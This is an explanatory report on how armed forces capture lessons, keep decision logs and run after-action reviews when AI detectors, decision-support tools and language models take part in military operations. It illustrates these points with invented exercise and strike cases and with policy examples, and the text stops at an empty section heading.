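# Lessons-learned processes for AI-enabled military operations

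## What counts as a lesson, and what changes when AI is involved

A lessons-learned process is the formal procedure an armed force uses to turn experience from trials, exercises and combat into changes in equipment, training and doctrine (its official guidance on how to fight). Armed forces need one because soldiers change posts every few years and take their knowledge with them, and because the unit that learns from a problem is often not the next one to face it.

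An observation is an unanalysed report that something went better or worse than expected. It becomes a lesson identified once analysts have found a cause and proposed a remedy, and a lesson learned only when someone has carried out the remedy and shown that it works. As NATO (2022) writes in the fourth edition of its lessons-learned handbook, "A lesson is not learned until something changes in the way we operate." But NATO does not always require proof that the remedy works. The handbook definition calls for confirmation "when necessary", and the glossary on NATO's *Lessons Learned* web page omits confirmation, so an approved and completed remedy is enough. The stricter definition, which always requires proof, is the useful one for AI, because engineers can install a remedy on schedule and find that it has barely changed the behaviour it was meant to fix.

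### What "AI-enabled" covers

An operation is AI-enabled when software built by machine learning does some of the sensing, analysis or recommending. The simplest case is an image detector, which takes a frame of drone or satellite imagery and returns boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a score. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a set threshold. A decision-support system gathers information from many sources and recommends options, such as which target to strike first, while a person makes the formal decision. Staff officers use language models, the software behind chatbots, to summarise reports and draft plans. In an autonomous vehicle the software also steers, so a wrong output can move the vehicle before anyone has looked at it.

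Some of these systems' errors are harder to notice than others. An object detector's mistake shows up on a saved image as a box in the wrong place. When a language model drops a caveat from a summary, the summary still reads well, and only someone who checks the original will notice the omission.

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for picking out objects in drone video. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (iGuRu.gr, 2026) describes a memo, seen by Reuters, that set out a plan to make it a programme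 of record, a status that brings long-term funding. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That month the Pentagon's AI chief credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, as *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports. With so many users, a fault in a shared component that one officer notices will probably appear at many other headquarters the same day.

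### The NATO cycle, step by step

An invented case will show how the cycle runs. A brigade on exercise flies a drone that carries an image detector over a range with 18 working tanks and 12 burnt-out hulks. The detector reports 29 working tanks, because it identifies all 18 correctly but mistakes 11 of the hulks for working ones. The brigade's gunners spend much of the afternoon targeting hulks.

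NATO's handbook divides the process into an analysis phase and an implementation phase. The analysis phase may begin with a collection plan, in which the commander specifies what kinds of lessons to look for and who will gather them, when and how. In this case the commander has asked for anything relevant to the new detector, so the exercise staff keep the imagery.

People record an observation when an outcome is better or worse than they expected. NATO's form has five fields: title, observation, discussion, conclusion and recommendation. The brigade's intelligence officer enters "Detector reports destroyed tanks as live" as the title. In the observation field, she states only the facts, that the detector reported 11 of 12 hulks as live. In the discussion, she compares what should have happened with what did, and includes the time and ammunition wasted. Her conclusion and recommendation are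 guesses at this stage, and the analysts will rewrite them.

A reviewer then checks that the form meets all four of these criteria: it rests on fact, not opinion; the problem lies in the system, not merely in one person's mistake; it describes the situation correctly; and someone has checked NATO's online lessons portal for an existing answer.

The second question fits people better than models. If a tired analyst mistakes a wreck for a tank, that is a simple error, and the form can reasonably stop there. A detector that makes the same mistake will tend to repeat it on similar wrecks, as will every other copy of that version. But all detectors produce some false alarms, and one that stays within its known error rate is performing as expected even when it is wrong. Observations should therefore usually report patterns of errors, which are hard to see from one headquarters. Ten reviewers could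 each reject a single false detection as trivial. NATO archives rejected observations without copying them to the library where other users look for lessons, so it might take a long time for anyone to connect the ten.

Analysts look for the root cause, the main reason the event happened. In the example, they ask the supplier about the images it used to train the detector. Hardly any showed wrecks, and labellers had marked those few "tank". The analysts recommend more pictures of wrecks, a separate "destroyed" label and a retrained detector. Until the retrained detector arrives, they want operators to check each detection on the thermal camera. This helps somewhat, though a working tank is also cold after standing all night with its engine off. The analysts must also name a tasking authority, the body that can decide on the remedy and commit resources to it. When the leaders of the headquarters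 that raised the matter endorse the findings, the remedy and the choice of tasking authority, the observation becomes a lesson identified.

The tasking authority now either approves the lesson or "notes" it. A noted lesson is filed for others to read, and the process ends without a remedy. Approval commits leaders to finding the resources, and the tasking authority assigns the work to one or more action bodies. For the detector, the action bodies are the office that manages the supplier's contract and the school that trains drone crews. Each writes an action plan, which has milestones and should also include a way to check the result. The contract office pays for the new images and the retraining, and the school changes its course.

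NATO calls that check validation, which means testing whether the remedy produced a measurable improvement. Suppose the contract office tries the retrained detector on a different range, again with 18 working tanks and 12 hulks. It now reports only one hulk as live, but it misses four of the working tanks. This resolves the original complaint but arguably makes the detector worse, since a missed tank can kill people, while shelling a wreck wastes ammunition. NATO allows a lesson to return to an earlier step when this happens, though when the handbook came out in June 2022, local managers needed help from NATO's lessons centre to move a portal entry back. After a second retraining, the detector does better, finding all 18 working tanks and reporting two hulks as live. The tasking authority then changes the entry's status to "lesson learned" and shares it.

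The full cycle can be slow, and NATO offers an abbreviated version for operations and exercises where it would not keep up.

The US joint programme, which covers all the services, uses different stages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's web page *Joint Lessons Learned Program* lists them as discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. Validation here means confirming that an observation is sound enough to pursue, and it happens before anyone has fixed anything. NATO's validation corresponds to the American evaluation stage. A footnote in NATO's handbook warns about the two uses of the word. The confusion could matter in a coalition, because a "validated" American entry may have no remedy yet. Machine-learning engineers use the word in another sense, calling the examples they hold back from training to tune a model "validation data".

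### Where a remedy can land

US staffs sort remedies with a checklist called DOTMLPF-P. For each heading, the table gives a possible remedy for the burnt-out tanks.

| Heading | What it covers | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Official guidance on how to fight | Require a second source before firing on a tank that is not moving |
| Organisation | How units are put together | Place an imagery analyst in the drone section |
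| Training | What people practise | Show crews how wrecks look on a thermal camera |
| Materiel | Equipment, including software | Retrain the detector with labelled wrecks |
| Leadership and education | How the force prepares those in charge | Teach commanders what a detector's score means |
| Personnel | Numbers and skills of people | Assign staff who can label imagery |
| Facilities | Buildings, ranges, infrastructure | Put burnt-out hulls on the test range |
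| Policy | Rules set above the level of the unit | Oblige suppliers to disclose what their training images show |

NATO's version has the same first seven headings, but the last is interoperability instead of policy. Under interoperability, allies might agree on a common label for destroyed vehicles, so that one country's detector does not pass wrecks to another country as targets.

The checklist is meant to stop people from settling on the first fix they think of. With AI, that fix will often be materiel, because retraining the model seems like the real repair and the other options seem like workarounds. But a commander can order a second look at stationary tanks the next morning, while a new model may be months away. The list also has no heading for data. A training set tends to go under materiel by default, although the people who label it belong under personnel and the rules on what a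 unit may record and keep belong under policy. A remedy such as collecting better pictures can therefore have several owners, any of whom can delay it.

### Who runs the process

The US Army built its system after the invasion of Grenada in 1983. According to the *History of the Army's Lessons Learned System*, the aftermath showed that the services had no means of capturing combat lessons. Army leaders had also realised that they were not systematically collecting lessons from the National Training Center, in which they had invested heavily. General John Wickham, then the Army's chief of staff, set up the Center for Army Lessons Learned on 1 August 1985 (U.S. Army, 2015). It first collected lessons in combat during the 1989 invasion of Panama.

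The *History* lists the components of the centre's early system as plan, collect, analyse, publish, distribute and archive. None of these steps requires anyone to carry out a remedy or to check one. The Center for Army Lessons Learned now describes a wider job that includes tracing root causes, taking emerging issues to an Army-wide forum that develops solutions across the DOTMLPF-P headings, and storing its material in a database that the services share.

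NATO opened the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon in September 2002. The centre runs the portal, trains lessons staff and assesses how well NATO headquarters follow the process, but it has no power to make a headquarters act. A newer centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, which NATO runs jointly with Ukraine, works on lessons from the war in Ukraine. At its 2010 conference, NATO named turning lessons identified into lessons learned as one of two major obstacles.

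De Boer, Eden and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A vision on the potential of AI in human expert input* that the way people now write and label observations does not ensure the quality that the lessons-learned process needs. The four authors, two of whom work at NATO centres, suggest that AI could assist with the writing and labelling or take it over, but they do not report a trial. If forces adopt the proposal, AI will help to write the reports they use to judge other software.

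### What changes when the software learned from data

In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a fault to an instruction that somebody wrote wrongly or left out. A detector also has code, but that code mostly performs arithmetic on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the detector's output with human labels on thousands of images and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. The detector can therefore report wrecks as live tanks even when every line of code is correct.

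In an invented example, 40 of 10,000 training images of tanks show wrecks, and the labellers have marked all 10,000 "tank". A detector that calls every wreck a tank gets a perfect score on those 40 images because its answers match the labels. If the labellers had marked the 40 "destroyed", a detector that got only those wrong would still be right on 99.6 per cent of the set, so training would do little to correct the mistake. The root cause is a lack of images labelled as wrecks, in a dataset that the brigade has never seen and that the supplier may not want to show.

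Behaviour can also change with each version. Retraining adjusts weights that the detector uses for everything, so a fix for wrecks can alter how it handles tanks under camouflage nets, as the four missed tanks in the example suggest. An unrelated update can also bring back a fault that a headquarters closed a year earlier. NATO tells its staffs to review best practices regularly because they go out of date. Lessons learned about a model need the same regular review because the evidence behind each one concerns a single version.

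### Two routes back into design

An observation reaches the designers through reports, after someone has noticed something, written it up, analysed it, persuaded others to act and assigned the work. With AI, the drone's recordings of the exercise can also be used as training data. If the imagery goes to labellers and then to the supplier, the next version of the detector will reflect the exercise even if nobody filed a report.

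The dataset route can be quick, and it can pick up things that no observer thought to mention. That is attractive in a war like Ukraine's, where the daily need to survive drove rapid learning (Hoagland, 2026, *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action*). But new data can change only the model, not doctrine or a commander's trust in a score, and it does not explain what went wrong. The report route is slow because it requires approvals, but those approvals also make a named person responsible for the remedy.

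Labels are the weak point. Suppose the operators accepted the detector's identification of 11 wrecks as live tanks, and the labellers, short of time, took that acceptance as confirmation. The next version will train on those false labels, and the error will be harder to remove. Preventing this requires ground truth, meaning what was really there, established independently of the system under review. Someone can walk up to a wreck on a range, but seldom under fire. Labellers who work only from saved detections will also never come across the tanks the detector missed, because a missed tank produces no box.

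One route can also change without the other. The drone school teaches crews to doubt any detection of a stationary tank. Some months later, a new software version trained on new imagery handles wrecks well, but nobody tells the school, so crews keep discarding good detections. Avoiding this requires a link in both directions. The observation has to identify the recordings and the software version, and the dataset needs provenance, a record of where each item came from, when it was collected and who changed it. NATO's handbook requires ten items of background information with each portal entry, including the date, the activity and the security classification. Software version is not among them, though an originator could put it in the optional reference field.

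## The logs and data a later review needs

After an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, reviewers want a couple of dozen facts, including the software version, which NATO's portal does not require. Most of these facts are available for only a few seconds. The picture on the screen changes, someone adds a report to the database, or the supplier updates the model overnight. Unless a program records the details at the time, reviewers have to rely on memory, and people remember what they decided much better than what they were looking at.

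### One decision in five layers

In another invented case, the brigade from the exercise is now at war. Its detector marks a vehicle under some trees as a tank. A language model summarizes recent reports on the area in three lines, ending with "no civilian activity". The fires officer, who decides what the artillery shoots at, approves the target 11 seconds after it reaches her screen. The next day a patrol finds a burnt-out tractor there.

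| Layer | What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor data and reports, with their age and provenance | What information did the system have? |
| Model | Version, settings, prompt, retrieved documents, output, confidence | What did the software make of it? |
| Interface | What was on the screen, and for how long | What could the officer see? |
| Person | Decision, time taken, any override, the reason | What did she do with it? |
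| Effect | Ground truth from an independent source | What was really there? |

At the input layer, reviewers need the exact frame the detector received. Drones usually compress video before sending it, but a detector on board may work from the uncompressed frames, so a rerun on the archived copy can produce a different result. Reviewers also need the age of each report. In this case, "no civilian activity" came from a patrol nine days earlier, and the farmers had since returned. Age and provenance are hardest to trace when databases are not connected, as in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

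At the model layer, suppose the detector scored the vehicle 0.58 for "tank" and 0.55 for "tractor". A log that keeps only the winning label makes a near tie look like a firm identification. The log should also record the threshold, because at 0.60 the detector would not have shown the officer the box. A score of 0.58 does not mean that 58 in 100 such boxes contain tanks, unless engineers have checked that the scores match actual frequencies. For the language model, the log should contain the whole prompt, including the developer's standing instructions, which the officer never sees.

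The officer saw a red symbol on a map and the word "tank". She had to click once to see the scores and twice to see the picture. If she never opened the picture, a course on recognising tractors would not have helped her, but moving the picture to the first screen might have. The interface log can show that a window was open for 11 seconds, but not that anyone read it.

Eleven seconds also means little on its own. Suppose the log holds 400 of the officer's approvals, with a median time of nine seconds, and two rejections. That could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or equally a sensible response to a detector that is nearly always right. To tell which, reviewers need ground truth for a sample of the 400 approvals, and her reasons for approvals as well as rejections. A system that requires a typed reason only when she disagrees makes agreement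 the easier choice and leaves no record of why she agreed.

Reviewers were unusually lucky here to have ground truth from the patrol. More often, the evidence comes from battle damage assessment, the phased military review of what a strike hit and with what effect. That assessment may rely on imagery from the same drone, and an assessor who reads "tank destroyed" from the same blurred picture is only repeating the original mistake.

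Finally, all five layers need a common identifier for the event. Without one, reviewers must match five logs from five machines by time.

### Clocks and reruns

Matching by time works only if the clocks agree. Suppose the detector finds the vehicle at 14:03:00 and the officer approves it at 14:03:11, but the drone's clock runs 15 seconds fast and stamps the detection 14:03:15. The logs then show her approving the target four seconds before the detector found it. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that she acted on something else, perhaps a phone call, and spend a week trying to trace it. If the target had been a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour, the same error would put it about 200 metres from its true position, possibly where a different truck was.

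A working clock can develop an error of that size in nine days without correction, since a cheap quartz oscillator that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day. Most military equipment can set its clock from satellite navigation signals, but those are among the first things an enemy jams. Each machine should therefore log when it last corrected its clock and by how much, so that analysts can work out the offset afterwards. Analysts also need separate timestamps for when the sensor captured the data, when the model produced its output, when that output appeared on the screen and when the person acted, because a video feed can arrive several seconds late and a single timestamp would not show the delay.

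A language model rerun on the same input often gives different text, whereas a detector that processes the same frame twice with the same weights and settings gives the same boxes or very nearly. The language model writes a piece of a word at a time, usually picking each piece at random in proportion to the probabilities it computes for every possible next piece. Suppose that at one point it has a 70 per cent chance of writing "no civilian activity" and a 30 per cent chance of writing "no recent reports of civilian activity". The chance that a rerun differs from the original there is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. With ten independent choices like that one, the chance that the rerun matches the original at all of them is 0.58 to the tenth power, or about 0.4 per cent.

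Even if engineers make the model always choose the most likely piece of text, its output can vary. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, sometimes change which piece it chooses when two are almost equally likely. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version of the model before the review. The log therefore has to include the text as the officer saw it. It also has to include the inputs, so that reviewers can check whether a caveat in the documents was lost and can run a counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the event with one factor changed. Reviewers can't rely on asking the model weeks later why it dropped the caveat, because it will generate a plausible new explanation rather than retrieve a record of what happened.

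### How much there is to store

Decision records are so small compared with drone video that lack of space is not a good reason to leave out even the full prompt and the retrieved documents. Drone video at 8 megabits a second takes up 1 megabyte a second, or 3.6 gigabytes an hour. A decision record with the scores, version numbers, times, button presses and a few paragraphs of text fits in about 10 kilobytes, so records for 1,000 targets take 10 megabytes, the same as ten seconds of video. Adding the full prompt and the retrieved documents might increase each record to 300 kilobytes, and 1,000 of those would take as much space as five minutes of video.

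Ten drones kept in the air around the clock produce 864 gigabytes of video a day, or about 315 terabytes a year. A national data centre can easily store that much, but a brigade headquarters that operates from vehicles can't, so someone has to decide what to delete.

Keeping only two minutes of video around each target would take 120 gigabytes for 1,000 targets, but it would lose the video of any tank that the detector missed. Keeping a random 2 per cent of the remaining video would take about 6 terabytes a year and give analysts a fair chance of finding frequent misses. Deletion dates should allow for allegations that a strike killed civilians, which may take weeks to reach a headquarters, and staff need a way to freeze the relevant files when one arrives.

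### The Vincennes tapes

The best-known example of how useful such records can be predates machine learning. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Several told investigators that it had been descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might.

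The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked aircraft by radar and ran on hand-written rules, had recorded its data on tape. The tapes showed that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit, and that it was transmitting a civilian identification code, although crew members had reported a military one. Without the tapes, the inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty would have had only sincere witnesses who broadly agreed, and it might well have concluded that the radar had failed or that the pilot had flown strangely. Instead it found that the equipment had worked and that people under great stress had misread or misreported its data.

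That finding moved attention to the interface. The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude. Operators read the altitude as a number on a small display at their own consoles. That display did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to compare successive readings in their heads, with only minutes to decide. The inquiry and the senior officers who endorsed it proposed changing the displays to make altitude stand out. Without the interface layer, a finding that the crew misread the altitude would have led only to more training.

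Later analysts pointed out that the airliner's track number had changed during the encounter and that the old number had passed to a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Someone who called up the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. The tapes did not settle whether this happened, because that depends on what each person had on the console at each moment. After more than three decades, it is still only a plausible explanation.

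### What the rules require in 2026

The main US policy on weapons that select their own targets, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), does not explicitly require a log of each decision. It requires designers to use technology and data that relevant staff can see into, audit and explain. It also repeats the department's principle that AI should be traceable, meaning that relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Since audits need records, a lawyer could read these provisions as a duty to keep logs. But the directive does not specify what a log should contain or how long to keep it, and its traceability language is mostly about how engineers build a system, not what the system did in a particular operation.

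Two of its other provisions come closer. After a system's initial operational test, the services must collect system data as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs, and the director also sets standards for collecting data once the system is in the field. Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, they must verify that a monitoring regime can detect changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use. Much of this depends on the director's office, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

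The directive applies to weapon systems. Software that recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons, such as Maven, probably falls outside it, although the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions cueing and prioritising targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating a software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would probably bring such software under the directive.

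The text may also change soon. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted in July that the update was still pending. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

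The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", Liang writes, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These requirements would be much closer to the five layers than anything in the directive. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate language would pass.

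For now the more detailed duties are in test policy. Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how, according to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The relevant manual is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Test plans under it must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and must use data and model versioning to identify how inputs and outputs have changed over time. Testers must document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. The test strategy must include data cards and model cards, short documents that describe where a dataset came from and what a model can and cannot do.

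Much of this would help a reviewer of the tractor strike examine the detector, but none of it would help with the summary, because the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for "robust data logging capabilities" in the testers' interface, but it leaves out human decision aids that do not physically act. It refers readers to the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) on testing AI itself, which is also guidance. Test logs also stop when the test ends. A programme could satisfy all of these documents and still field a system that keeps very little of what operators see and do in combat.

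Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). An entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, lists human responsibility, understanding and reliability among the publication's principles. Related guidance deals more directly with records. The law firm Burges Salmon describes advice to track models with an auditable record and to write a "system card" that serves as the single source of truth about a system's risks and surroundings. *Principles into Practice*, a tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, treats reporting incidents and malfunctions, and acting on those reports, as part of an AI system's life cycle. Most of this guidance concerns the system as a whole, so a system card would help reviewers of the tractor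 strike learn which detector the brigade had, but not what was on the fires officer's screen.

Version 1.1, from November 2024, still appears to be current. An article written after September 2025 on the Australian Army's professional site, The Cove, treats it as the British standard. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing the standard's first part.

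### Why the record is often incomplete

Logging costs least when engineers design it in from the start. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommended that military systems have built-in infrastructure for recording data about themselves and a secure pipeline to collect, store and share it. The argument was partly economic, since exercises and real missions already generate evidence that testers otherwise pay to create, but testers can't get most of it. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also wants operational testers involved while the requirements are still open, so that systems have the instruments to supply the data. An office that asks for a log after the design is fixed may find, for example, that a detector never passes its lower-scoring labels to any other program, and that extracting them requires a new software release.

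The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, expects that making autonomous systems transparent will require special instruments and probably extensive logging. It warns that limits on space, weight and power will sometimes restrict these instruments. On a small drone, a recorder takes up space and weight that could go to the battery or the detector. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems notes that software that monitors a running system usually slows it somewhat, and advises keeping the slowdown small when the monitor is fielded with the system.

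Some platforms never return, because an attack drone destroys its own memory when it hits its target and the enemy shoots down others. Reviewers can see only the data that these platforms sent by radio before they were lost. The flights that end worst therefore tend to leave the least data, which also skews any training data that engineers build from the platforms that return.

The radio link is often too slow for video. At 250 kilobits a second, it would need 32 times the capacity to carry an 8-megabit stream, but it can send a 10-kilobyte decision record in about a third of a second. A sensible design has the drone send the record and perhaps one still image at once, store the video on board, and upload it after landing, if the drone survives. Moving computing closer to the front line helps the troops but makes logs harder to collect. The Runway, an Australian air force site, describes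 an effort to bring AI to the front line with smaller computing nodes. Each node adds another place where logs can be wiped or lost before anyone reads them.

If the enemy recovers a drone intact, they would learn from its log what the detector recognises and which disguises lower its scores. Encryption removes much of this risk, because the drone can carry a key that only locks files while the key that opens them stays at headquarters. Some forces might prefer a drone that erases its log when it comes down where the enemy could recover it, but then their own reviewers lose the record too.

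Classification can keep records from people with a legitimate need to see them. Drone video may be secret and a satellite image more sensitive, and a file that combines them generally takes the higher marking. An engineer who could explain why the detector scored "tank" and "tractor" almost equally may lack the clearance to open that file, and an ally whose gunners fired the shells may not be allowed to see it. Keeping the video, the image and the detector's scores in separate files with a shared identifier lets staff release the scores without the satellite image.

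In a memo reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the Pentagon calls outdated classification and declassification processes "endangering" to its mission. It is launching a pilot that uses AI to manage them. If the pilot works, it could free many records that are now held in the wrong compartment, but someone will also have to log the AI's mistakes. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post about data from the 2026 war with Iran makes a similar complaint about classification barriers, incompatible systems and weak metadata, the labels that give a file's source, time and reliability. The complaint is sound, although the writer invests in defence technology and has an interest in selling a solution.

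Sometimes the supplier holds the records. Porter and colleagues reported that proprietary concerns had already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to testers, and they urged the Pentagon to obtain rights to the decision software and the data it generates. The Department of Defense test manual now tells test organisations to work with programme managers on contract terms that give access to training data, trained models and the developer's version records. That access would let reviewers examine how the supplier built the detector. The manual's list is open-ended but does not mention logs from a fielded system in use, so a contract has to cover access to those logs separately, including how long the supplier keeps them. If a hosted language model's prompts are deleted after 30 days and an inquiry opens on day 45, reviewers cannot inspect them even if the contract gives them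 the right to.

Operators may not want a machine timing them. The fires officer knows that someone who has never had 40 targets waiting could one day read out "approved in 11 seconds" at a court martial. Civil aviation has had a similar argument for decades. American airline pilots have long flown with voice recorders, but their unions have resisted video cameras in the cockpit. The objection is partly justified, because viewing times are easy to misread and people who know they are being timed may leave a picture open to look diligent. Commanders can address part of it by deciding in advance who may read the personal layer and for what purpose, and by keeping names separate from the timings until an investigation needs them. The log could also protect operators. If the officer had opened the picture and typed that she doubted it before her commander overruled her, the log might be the only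 proof that she had done so.

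## After-action reviews of exercises with AI on the team

An after-action review is a structured discussion, held soon after an event, of what was planned, what happened, why, and what to change. A fires officer who fears a court martial may speak more freely in one. US Army units of every size hold these reviews, and many of the observations that reach a lessons-learned system start there.

### How a review runs

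The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides the discussion into four parts. The participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what happened, decide what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task differently next time. The facilitator is either the unit's own leader or an observer-controller/trainer, who watches the exercise, helps control it and leads the discussion afterwards. According to the guide, commanders should put experience ahead of rank when they choose observers. For example, they should choose a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant over a more senior sergeant who has not.

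A squad can hold an informal review on the spot, using pinecones to represent its members. Leaders start planning a formal review six to eight weeks before the exercise. They allow 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon and about two hours for a battalion or larger unit. Everyone in a squad or platoon attends, but a larger unit's review may include only its leaders, other key people and the commander of the opposing force.

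In the review of the exercise where the detector reported 11 burnt-out hulks as working tanks, the facilitator begins with the order, which was to destroy the enemy's working tanks by dusk. The opposing commander says that hardly anyone fired at them. The gunners say they hit the targets they were given. An observer reads from his notes that at 14:20 a gunner asked whether his target was a wreck, and an officer replied that the system had identified it as a tank. Observers write down the time of each entry so that they can merge their notes, and here the note stops an argument about who said what. The group agrees that nobody looked at the thermal camera, and that from tomorrow a named sergeant will check every tank that isn't moving.

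Morrison and Meliza (1999) point out in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* that in exercises, as in combat, uncertainty obscures the causal links between what individuals do and how the mission ends. No single participant could therefore work out those links alone.

Training Circular 7-0.1, the Army's current manual on after-action reviews, has a chapter on what should follow a review. According to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), a unit may retrain immediately, revise its standing procedures, or share the lesson with others.

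The guide warns leaders against letting the review become a critique, which gives only one viewpoint and focuses on what went wrong. An Army fact sheet, AOKM's *After Action Reviews*, adds that a review should not judge individual success or failure. The practical reason is that people who expect a rating to hurt them can become defensive and share less, according to research on job appraisals cited in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). Only the officer who told the gunner to trust the system knows why he did, and he has little reason to explain if his promotion depends on the answer. But a review is never completely separate from evaluation. The group measures itself against published task standards, the Army uses reviews to assess how well a unit is trained, and a commander who sat through the discussion will remember it.

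### Whether reviews improve performance

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, with 2,136 participants. Average performance was about two-thirds of a standard deviation better with a debrief than without one (an effect size of 0.67). If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed team would beat about 75 per cent of teams without a debrief. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 25 per cent, which probably refers to the move from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not to a 25 per cent rise in a raw measure such as targets hit. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulated and real tasks.

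A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) also found a benefit. The Australian Catholic University rates its quality as fairly low because it did not analyse how much the results varied between studies and its checks for publication bias were mixed. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. Both analyses also mainly concern people reviewing people. Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tests of computer-aided reviews that train people to work with robots and found none (*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*).

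### From memory to charts

Technology is common in after-action reviews, but its role is narrow. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) examined 113 after-action reviews from 91 studies and found that in 92 per cent of them technology helped people perform the task, as a simulator does.

Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Bourke, writing for the Modern War Institute, complains of reviews in which events blur together and opinions dominate the discussion. He developed the Data Assessment Tool at the Joint Pacific Multinational Readiness Center, which trains US Army units in places such as Hawaii, Alaska and the Philippines. Observers fill in a short digital form for each event, such as a fire mission, a drone sighting or a friendly-fire incident. Within seconds the software posts the report to a shared channel, adds it to a list and updates charts of battle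 damage, medical evacuation times and supply shortfalls. Observers in the jungle often have no internet connection, so they read the form over the radio to an operator who types it in. The centre built the tool from office software the Army already had, at no extra cost, and Bourke writes that the other combat training centres will adopt it.

The tool spares analysts the hours they used to spend turning reports into something a commander could look at. Its charts only add up what observers typed, so a count of damaged tanks will include any hulk that an observer mistook for a tank. To be useful for reviewing AI, the forms would also need to record what the software recommended and whether the staff followed it. Bourke reports no comparison of units that trained with the tool and units that trained without it.

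In the 2026 abstract *Reducing Manual Reconstruction in AAR*, Mamula writes that reviewers still piece events together by hand and argue over what the evidence supports. Mamula proposes software that would build a timeline from existing exercise data and note how reliable the data are. The same data would always produce the same timeline, and observers would still make the judgements. The abstract gives no results.

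### Passing observations on

The Army uses a system called Quick-Fire to share review findings with people who weren't at the exercise. It collects observations from exercises, experiments and operations and turns them into finished lessons. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024), a page the Army has since updated, describes Quick-Fire's move from a shared website to Vantage, the Army's data platform. Users can now ask questions in ordinary language, and generative AI answers from observations, doctrine and other documents, with links to the passages it used. It also summarises videos and drafts after-action reports. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists readiness data and observations from the joint lessons database among the current sources. For 2026, Hillner planned to add observers' reports, reviews and video from the training centres, and to use machine learning to find patterns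 and recommend solutions.

Sorting reports is probably more valuable than summarizing them, because software that groups similar reports could connect the false detections that separate headquarters dismiss as trivial. Summarizing is also riskier, because if a draft leaves out "only when the tank is stationary", the unit that reads it will learn to distrust the detector altogether. A careful reader can use the links to catch this, but Hillner gives no figures on how often the summaries are right.

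The Air Force relies more on people. According to Prince's *Assessing for Lethality*, its observers join the planners months before a large exercise, record interviews and write papers on the risks they find, and the programme briefs senior leaders on progress every six months. This keeps someone responsible for each problem, but a supplier could replace the model more than once between briefings.

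### When one of the participants is software

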